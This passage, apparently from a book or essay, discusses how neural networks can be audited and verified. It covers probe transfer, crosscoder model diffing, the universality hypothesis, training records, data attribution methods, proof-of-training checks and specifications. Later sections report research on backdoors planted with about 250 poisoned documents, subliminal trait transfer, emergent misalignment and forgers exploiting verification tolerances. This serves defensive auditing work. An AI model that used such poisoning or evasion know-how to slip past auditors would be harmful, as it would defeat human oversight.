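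Researchers can show that software carries over between models by running it on many of them. For a method, they have to refit it to models they didn't use to develop it and report the failures. A finding carries over only if researchers can use it to correctly predict something about a model before anyone has checked the model for it.

### Running the same software

Most language models are transformers, which repeat one kind of block dozens of times. Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step that processes each position in the text separately. Both steps add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through the whole network. Because the models share this structure, code that records the residual stream halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, needs little change to work on Gemma 3 12B, which has 48.

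Developers publish weights in a few standard file formats, and interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens use the same names for corresponding locations in dozens of models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) applies one kind of measurement to 45 language, image and mixed models. The tools in the annual verification competition read many kinds of network from shared formats. A large codebase, by contrast, may mix C, assembly, Python and configuration files, each with its own conventions and tools.

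But programmers have had portable tools for much longer. A compiler accepts any valid program in its language, and static analysers search for common faults in code that the analysers' makers have never seen. When a type checker for Rust or Java accepts a program, it rules out a whole class of errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number, whereas recording a network's activations doesn't by itself rule out any.

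Running the same code on different models doesn't guarantee comparable results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that activations typically varied by about 0.1 in Llama and by 60 to 85 in Gemma. Adding 1 to an activation would therefore be a large change in Llama but a negligible one in Gemma. Similarly, some server modes that were deterministic on Llama failed on Gemma.

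### What researchers have to redo

A probe takes little work to refit to another model if its labels describe the text. Sadeghi and Becker used the same true and false answers, and the same positive and negative reviews, for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and only had to record new activations. But to study how each model represents not knowing an answer, they needed labels from that model's own behaviour, because the models differ in which questions they can answer. To get these labels, they had each model answer 4,000 questions six times.

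Feature dictionaries, the lists of features that sparse autoencoders and similar tools learn, take more compute to build. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that fitting a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of a layer, usually took about three hours on one high-end GPU. Testing different settings on one layer of the small model Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 such GPUs and 10 billion tokens of text to cover Llama 3.1 8B. These amounts of compute are small compared with what training the models themselves requires.

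The new features also need names, and researchers can't just copy them from an old dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model can differ in most of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Kurochkin (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But a backdoor's trigger can also be a rare surface pattern, so an auditor can't safely ignore the unstable features.

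If a developer only tunes or compresses an existing model, researchers can often reuse its dictionary. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries for the base model worked almost as well on the tuned model as new ones did, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a published dictionary to copies of Gemma 3 1B with half the weights removed. The dictionary left 1.1 percent of the variation in the original's activations unexplained, and 2.4 or 7.7 percent in the copies, depending on how the researchers chose which weights to remove.

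Averages like these can hide important changes between models. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), dictionaries for the base version of Gemma did nearly as well overall on the chat version as dictionaries with extra training on chats. But they reproduced the direction for refusing requests less accurately, with a similarity of 0.86 instead of 0.98. Developers create refusal largely through tuning, so a dictionary made before tuning may be weakest on the behaviour an auditor wants to check. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which a dictionary trained on chats captured the refusal feature, but one trained on general text missed it.

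### Finding what changed

When a new version of a program comes out, programmers usually read the diff, a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. If two networks have the same architecture, an exact diff of their weights is easy to produce but nearly useless, because further training can change almost every weight slightly. Networks with different architectures have no matching weights to compare.

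Model diffing compares activations instead. A crosscoder, one tool for this, is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features from two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has a direction in each model, and if the direction's length is close to zero in one model, the feature may belong only to the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used this method to compare pairs of saved versions from a training run, which took about six hours per pair on one GPU.

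Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model alone. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Changing the Qwen feature's value increased or decreased censorship on topics sensitive in China. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Unlike probing, the method didn't require anyone to suspect these differences in advance.

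A crosscoder can miss features that differ between two models, whereas a software diff shows every changed line. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this on artificial data for which they knew the real differences. Their version of the crosscoder found more of them than an ordinary one did, but usually raised more false alarms. For real models, the full set of differences isn't known in advance. Even a complete diff, however, doesn't show what a change will do.

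### The universality hypothesis

Checking a new model would be much easier if all networks learned the same things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that different models form similar features, connected by similar circuits. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

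A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that different networks were learning the same weights between corresponding neurons. He also said that the early layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, looked familiar, but that its late layers contained abstract neurons very different from anything the team had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon".

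In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they looked for neurons in the others that responded to the same parts of a 100-million-token text. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) had close counterparts in the medium-sized version, and about 4 percent did in the small version. Most of the matched neurons had a clear meaning. One, for example, responded to medical text.

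The five models could still have learned the same things. Networks spread features over many neurons, so two models could contain the same features in different directions. More recent tests therefore convert directions from one model to another.

Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear conversion between each pair of their models, then used it to move probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance performance. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a transferred probe that kept 85 percent would score 0.84. Directions for changing a model's behaviour kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved directions that switch the language of an answer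 from a small Gemma model to a larger one in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). This worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Murphy and Brostow went further and moved directions between models that process text and models that process images. They used gradients to find, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. In one test, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama, which was trained only on text, and added it to the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL then called a dog in a photograph an elephant, but only in the half of the picture where they had added the vector. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, such changes worked 92 percent of the time. A single rotation, fitted on other words, was enough to convert the vectors.

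This is strong evidence that models represent ordinary words and objects in similar ways. The evidence was weaker for image classifiers that had never seen text, because transferred vectors had only about a fifth of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

### Similar activations, different reasoning

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Their evidence included similarity scores that rise with model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that overall similarity largely stopped growing after they corrected for the models' width and depth. Similarity in which items were neighbours still grew, so two models might both place "cat" next to "dog", but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026),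 in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the trend, so wider convergence remains an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can settle it without first specifying what counts as the same representation.

High similarity between models' activations may also reveal little about how the models reach their answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models' activations on 800 reasoning problems, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The score was 0.88 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right, but only 0.27 in later layers. A probe trained to predict whether one model would be right was 66 percent accurate on another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 63 percent accurate.

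In another of their comparisons, models with random weights scored 0.86, while trained models scored 0.61. Untrained networks can therefore look alike just because their architectures are similar.

Murphy and Brostow, by contrast, found more agreement between models in late layers than in early ones. But they compared directions for single words, which every language model must eventually output, while Usama and Chang compared activations on whole problems. Both findings could hold if models represent words similarly but reason through problems differently.

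### One task, two algorithms

Small neural networks can reach the same answers with different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. They found that small changes in the networks' settings led to different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 390 degrees, the same as 30, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, as it does for 5 and 8 and any other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network finds the answer by identifying which line the point is on.

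Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm is unreliable when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because the point halfway between them is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 33 percent of sums right, compared with 91 percent for three circles. A tester who had studied only this network would concentrate on opposite numbers, but would have no reason to do that with a Clock network.

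McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one more general algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. They compare the two to programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure, though only for modular addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of tasks and could predict what kinds of circuit a network might learn, but not which ones a particular network would learn.

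When networks share a general algorithm, knowing it helps people understand them, because it suggests what to look for. It helps less with verification, because many faults are in the details of each implementation. For example, many operating systems implement TCP's SACK feature from the same published standard, but the 1998 flaw was in OpenBSD's own code.

Results from larger models fit this pattern. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared how two code-writing models handle 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. The models were moderately similar in which concepts had dedicated neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. But the clearest signals were around layers 17 to 19 in one model and 6 to 7 in the other, so an investigator who patched the layer that mattered in the first model would probably be looking in the wrong part of the second.

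### New architectures

Tools built for one architecture may need changes for the next, and the standard transformer is already changing. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token. A neuron in one of its sub-networks has no activation for tokens sent to other sub-networks, so a table of activations has gaps. The model also compresses its record of earlier text, which makes it harder to measure the attention between individual words. Its residual stream consists of several parallel lists that each layer mixes together, so anyone using a tool designed for a single list has to specify what it should read.

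Other designs raise different problems. Hybrid models such as Jamba replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress everything read so far into a running summary. The summary has no separate entry for each word, so an investigator can't replace what the layer stored about just one of them. Researchers have also trained models to reason by feeding their activations back in as input instead of writing out each step. This would leave much less written reasoning to check.

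The more general methods should still work after changes like these. Researchers have already used sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B and activation experiments on Mamba, neither of which is a standard language model. As long as a network consists mostly of differentiable arithmetic on lists of numbers, people can record its activations and compute gradients. But they no longer know in advance where to look, and they lose some of the tools that depend on knowing this. Programming languages change too, but today's C compilers still accept most C code from the 1990s.

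### The same instructions, different programs

The main objection to relying on uniformity is that networks with the same structure can have very different content. A word processor and a piece of ransomware can use the same processor instructions, so one disassembler can translate both into readable form, but studying the word processor won't reveal what the ransomware does. If weights are like a compiled program, as Olah suggests, two transformers may be no more alike than two programs for the same chip.

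In practice models are more alike, because developers train them on much the same text. This helps findings carry over when they concern what the models share, such as the meanings of ordinary words. But an auditor also needs to find what is peculiar to the new model, which a theory of what all models share won't reveal. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes a tension between wanting models to be universal and wanting to detect meaningful differences between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one such difference, the censorship feature in Qwen, by examining Qwen itself. They could not have found it by studying Llama alone.

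## The training record as an audit trail

An auditor can also learn what is peculiar to a new model by studying how its developers made it. A complete training record contains the data and the order in which it was used, the code, the settings and random seeds, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Programmers have long used a codebase's history to work out when a fault appeared and what the person who introduced it was trying to do.

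### What the two kinds of record contain

| Training record | Nearest equivalent in an old codebase |
|---|---|
| Every document, in the order the model saw it | Every change to the code, with its date and author |
| Checkpoints | Old versions, which may need old tools to run |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Build scripts and compiler settings |
| Logs of errors, crashes and test scores | Bug reports (tickets) and test results |
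| Notes on why the developers chose the data and settings | Commit messages, design documents and the memories of developers, some of whom have left |

A training record can show what happened more completely than a codebase's history can, because the training software can log every step. The histories of old codebases often have gaps. For example, the history in the main Linux repository begins in 2005, 14 years after the project started.

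A codebase records the reasons for changes better than a training log does. A commit message is a note that a programmer attaches to a change, such as "reject a bad starting number, because it can crash the kernel". A training log can show that step 40,000 used certain documents and changed 32 billion weights by certain amounts, but nobody chose those amounts. Developers do have reasons for larger choices. For example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that they put instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning into a middle stage of training to prepare the model for later stages. This explains why the data is there, but not what any neuron does with it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a person could listen to a description of every image and label in a dataset and still not understand the dataset as a whole.

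### Dating a behaviour and removing data

If a fault is absent from one version of a program and present in a later one, a programmer can find the change that introduced it by testing the version halfway between them and continuing to halve the range. Searching the 14,344 sets of changes in Linux 6.19 this way would take about 14 tests. The change it finds is often only a few lines long and has a message and a name attached.

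Checkpoints allow the same kind of search, but the result is less precise. If developers saved 1,000 checkpoints while training on 5.5 trillion tokens, ten tests could narrow the search to two neighbouring checkpoints, with 5.5 billion tokens between them. The behaviour may also have developed gradually. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. They tested it on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order they had left out of the training data. At four successive checkpoints, the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of them, and a third of the way through training it solved all 200.

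Developers can find out which data a skill depends on by returning to a checkpoint and training again without some of the training data. Lee and colleagues did this from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removing an eighth of the remaining training text each time and averaging the results over three runs.

| Text removed | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
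| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Calculations written as computer code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The model needed the worked examples, though perhaps partly because they had the same format as the test problems. This kind of experiment gives the most direct evidence available from a training record, and it resembles undoing a change to a program to see whether a fault goes away. But a programmer can undo a change in minutes, whereas each row of the table took three training runs, so nobody could repeat the experiment for each of several billion documents.

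### Estimating the effect of one example

Data attribution is an attempt to predict the results of such experiments without running them. The best-known tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a query q as

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, on the training example z and the query q. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, a small change in the weights raises the loss on the other examples more, so removing one example moves the weights less. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on the query would rise if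 the developers retrained the network without z.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and always predicts θ. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x and H is 1. Training on 100 numbers that average 3 sets θ to 3. Suppose the query is 5 and the training example is a 6.

- The gradient on the query is 3 − 5 = −2.
- The gradient on the training example is 3 − 6 = −3.
- The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, which is 0.06 after dividing by 100.

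The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 would raise the loss on the query by 0.06. Retraining on the other 99 numbers gives θ ≈ 2.97 and raises the loss from 2 to 2.061, so the estimate is nearly exact. A training example of 1 has a negative influence because it pulls θ away from 5.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change in the weights would increase the loss, but developers usually stop training large networks before then. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, ignores curvature and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC estimates it layer by layer from much smaller matrices.

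Sindlinger and colleagues tested all three methods on small language models. They removed from the training text every sentence they could find with a certain property, then trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences probably taught the first model the answer. A good method should rank those sentences highest.

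How well this worked depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right grammatical pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, no method exceeded 35 percent. Many of the sentences that didn't match were still loosely relevant, such as one about a boy who hurt his knee.

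Facts were hard to trace even by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that Wikipedia had covered at least ten times, the model's score fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. Some of its right answers must have come from lucky guesses, related text or sentences that the filter missed. An auditor may therefore have no good way to tell which document taught the model a fact.

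Repetition makes tracing harder too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so that only the researchers' own documents could be the source. A method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. One cause is that the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If p is 0.99, this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, so text that the model has learned thoroughly produces little signal. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

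### Following the gradient back through training

The most accurate method, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids the Hessian. It works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in the weight given to each example would have affected the final model. Its algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves some of the intermediate states of the training run and recomputes the rest as needed, which requires training to be deterministic.

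Researchers judge such methods by removing random sets of examples, retraining, and checking how well the method predicted which removals would affect the loss most. A score of 1 means the method ranked the removals perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1 percent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of a language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 and roughly zero, respectively. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed more data, because it extrapolates from tiny changes.

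MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as the original training for each question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) spreads this computation over many questions. Its methods can measure a weighted mixture of several answers in one pass back through training, then estimate the separate influences from a small number of mixtures.

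However, MAGIC did badly when Lee and colleagues tried it on a long training run, for a language model with 86 million parameters trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. The quantity MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45 percent of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but they scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the scores were 0.86 to 0.99.

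Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training method, the new ranking of individual pieces of text had almost nothing in common with the old one, although the importance of whole categories, such as worked examples, did carry over. An auditor can therefore use such a ranking to explain one model, but a developer has little reason to expect that deleting the worst-ranked text will improve the next one.

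### Searching an open record

Outsiders can do this work only if they have the record. An important early release was Pythia, a set of language models that Stella Biderman and colleagues published in 2023. The models were trained on public data in a known order, and each has 154 checkpoints. The fullest recent example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, the intermediate checkpoints, the code and the training logs.

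The institute also runs OLMoTrace, which searches its models' training data for exact matches to text in their answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace showed web pages with the same words.

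Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without it. A missing match is also weak evidence, because the model may have learned the idea from text with different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code stopped OLMoTrace from finding the code's source, except in very short passages.

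### Rebuilding the same weights

All of this assumes that the record is accurate. Programmers check a similar assumption with reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit, so people can confirm that a program they downloaded came from the published code. A release can differ from the published code. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. The attacker had put part of it only in the release files, so someone who read the public repository would not have seen all of it.

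If an outsider could rebuild a model's weights exactly from the training record, this would be strong evidence that the record was complete. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Masayuki Hatta lists what determines a model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software tools, the hardware and the resulting weights. Publishing all of these doesn't guarantee that someone who repeats the training will get the same weights. The random numbers can depend on how the work was divided among machines, as well as on the seed. Different chips and software versions also round differently, and several parts of a chip may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The deterministic code in *DeepSeek-V4* fixes that order. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a difference in the final digit can grow over many steps and produce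 a different model.

Hatta cites earlier work that reproduced seven smaller models exactly, but thinks demanding a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model would be unrealistic. One widely used definition of open-source AI requires only enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That is enough for someone who wants a similar model, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects that the developer left something out, because a rebuilt model that lacks the suspicious behaviour might differ only by chance.

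### Checking part of a record

Hatta suggests having outsiders rebuild only parts of the training run, within a numerical tolerance set in advance. Researchers have worked on checks like this since at least 2021, under names such as "proof of learning" and "proof of training data". A typical check has three steps.

1. The developer publishes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of every checkpoint and every batch of data, and so can't alter them later without detection.
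2. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The verifier repeats the training between each pair and checks that the result is close enough to the recorded one.

Repeating a random sample of training intervals works well against large deceptions. If the developer falsified 15 percent of the intervals between checkpoints, a verifier who repeats 20 of them at random has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one falsified interval. If the developer falsified one interval in 1,000, the chance is 2 percent. The tolerance is another weakness. It has to be wide enough to allow for rounding differences in honest training runs, and researchers have shown that a forger can exploit it.

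A developer could instead produce a cryptographic proof that the recorded procedure led to the published weights. The verifier could check the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data, which would suit companies that want to keep their data secret. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the training, so sampling is more practical for large models.

Both methods can only show that the record matches the model. If the developer trained the model on a harmful document and recorded it honestly, the model will still pass both checks.

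### Who has the records, and what a replay would cost

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the training records of their leading models but publish neither the weights nor the data. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models and a long report, which gives the size of the largest model's training text (33 trillion tokens) but does not include the text. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is far too general to trace a behaviour to a document. Companies have legal as well as commercial reasons for secrecy, since training data can include personal information and copyrighted work that they may not be allowed to redistribute. In practice, only a company's own staff and the auditors it chooses can use the training records of the most capable models as an audit trail.

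Ettinger and colleagues report that training the first Olmo 3 reasoning model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 56 days include time lost to crashes and time spent repeating the later stages with different settings. They also trained two versions side by side in the middle stage and merged them. A replay could skip the failed attempts, but only if the record showed which runs contributed to the final model.

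By a common rule of thumb, training computation is proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. On that basis, the first stage of training for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model took about nine times as much computation as Olmo 3's, so a replay would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Even for Olmo 3, using MAGIC on the whole run would cost $8 million to $14 million per question, if it worked at that scale. By contrast, rebuilding a large program from its source code usually takes hours at most.

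### Data that looks harmless

The trail is most useful when a bad behaviour comes from data that looks bad, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can also come from data that looks harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent to 50 percent.

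An auditor could read all 10,000 lists without finding anything about wolves. A record of where the lists came from would be more useful, because it would include the teacher's instructions. In real use, though, the teacher might have a trait that nobody had asked for or noticed. Nief and colleagues cite a study that found the effect disappears if training skips the numbers that the teacher and the student would have predicted differently. An auditor who still had both models could therefore find the part of the data that carried the trait.

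The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small addition to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The best size for the addition varied from animal to animal. The 50 percent figure came from using the same standard introductory instructions in training and testing. When the test left out those instructions, the figure fell to 13 percent. An auditor therefore needs the settings as well as the data. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

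In emergent misalignment, the training data does look bad, but its effects are much broader than one would expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

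With the record, the developers can easily find the source of this change by comparing the model before and after a short round of fine-tuning on a known dataset. Predicting the change from the record would have been much harder, because the flawed code had a broad effect in only one of two contexts, and a scan for insecure code would have flagged both datasets. To trace a broad change like this one, an auditor also has to measure how training examples influence a general tendency, not just one answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence in a way that allows this for any measure of behaviour that has a gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the usual measure tends to find examples that share the query's general subject, while a measure based on the trait itself finds the relevant examples more directly.

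Deliberate poisoning is even harder to trace, because it can involve so few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and they worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

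The experiments didn't use datasets as large as the one OLMoTrace searches. If 250 documents were also enough there, they would make up one document in 13 million, and a random sample of a million documents would have only about an 8 percent chance of including any of them. Someone who knew the backdoor's trigger phrase could find them in seconds with an index like OLMoTrace's. Someone who had seen the model misbehave could try data attribution, though Yu and colleagues' results suggest that standard methods may work poorly when the model could have learned the same thing from many documents. An auditor who has neither the phrase nor an example of the bad behaviour has no query to start from, even with a complete record.

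## What is lost when nobody designed the parts

The main objection to the argument that networks are easier to verify starts from the fact that neither a complete training record nor access to the weights shows what a model ought to do. The record would show how the model came to behave as it does, and the weights show what it does now.

1. Verifying a system means comparing what it does with a specification of what it should do.
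2. Weights, activations, gradients and training records are evidence about what a network does and how it came to do it.
3. No amount of evidence about what a system does can settle what it should do.
4. So even perfect access gives engineers only half of what they need to verify a network.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't rule out that engineers can get the other half from somewhere else, or prove that programmers have it.

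### A wrong line and a wrong weight

Suppose a parking app contains this function:

```
// Returns 0 once the ticket has expired.
Minutes minutesLeft(Time expiry, Time now) {
    return max(0, now - expiry);
}
```

A reader can see, without running the code or knowing anything else about the app, that the programmer subtracted the times in the wrong order. The types show that the inputs are clock times and the result is a number of minutes, so subtraction makes sense. But the name suggests that the result should shrink as time passes, and now − expiry grows. The comment confirms the mistake. If a ticket expired at 15:00, the function should return 0 at 15:10, but it returns 10. At 14:40 it returns 0, although the driver has 20 minutes left.

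A single neuron can do the same calculation. It multiplies the expiry time by −1 and the current time by 1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The right weights for calculating the time left would be 1 and −1. An investigator with full access can read both weights and work out what the neuron computes for every possible input. But that doesn't reveal a mistake, because −1 and 1 would be correct for calculating how long a driver has overstayed, which the app might need to work out fines.

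Finding the error requires information from outside the weights. A few examples would be enough, such as "expires at 15:00, now 14:40, answer 20", and training data often record what the makers wanted in this way. But examples usually describe only the output of the whole network. In a large network, nobody has decided what a particular neuron in the twelfth layer should compute. If it computes the time overstayed instead of the time remaining, that may not be a mistake, because later layers may have learned to use that value. It is therefore often unclear what it would mean for a single weight to be wrong, even when the network gives a wrong answer.

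### Parts that people can check separately

Designers also divide a program into parts, each with a contract that specifies what the part may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its output. The contract for minutesLeft might be that, given two times on the same day, it returns the minutes until the ticket expires, or 0 if it already has. Another programmer can then write code that sends a reminder when ten minutes remain, and test it without looking inside minutesLeft.

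If a program has ten parts and each can behave in 1,000 ways, checking the parts separately takes 10,000 cases, whereas checking every combination takes 10³⁰. The contracts let engineers combine the separate results. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura points out that ordinary tests don't combine like this, because two components can each pass their own tests and still make different assumptions about each other. If each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is correct with respect to that specification.

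Contracts also show which part to repair. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another read it as newton-seconds. Either program would have worked with one that used the same units. The interface specification required newton-seconds, so the first program was at fault. Without the specification, investigators could have found the mismatch but not determined which program was wrong.

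Engineers can treat a whole network as one part of a larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for such a system into three steps. In an insulin pump, for example, a network might take a blood-sugar level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and output a number that the pump multiplies by 20 to get a dose.

- A network verifier proves that the output never exceeds 0.5 for any input between 0 and 1.
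- An engineer proves that any network with this property, once its output is multiplied by 20, never asks for more than 10 units.
- An engineer proves that the pump's software allows at most six doses a day, so the patient never receives more than 60 units a day from any component that asks for at most 10 at a time.

The last two proofs hold for every network that meets the condition, so an engineer has to redo only the first after retraining the network. This compositional checking works as well here as in conventional software. But it doesn't show that the doses are right, since a network that always outputs zero would also pass.

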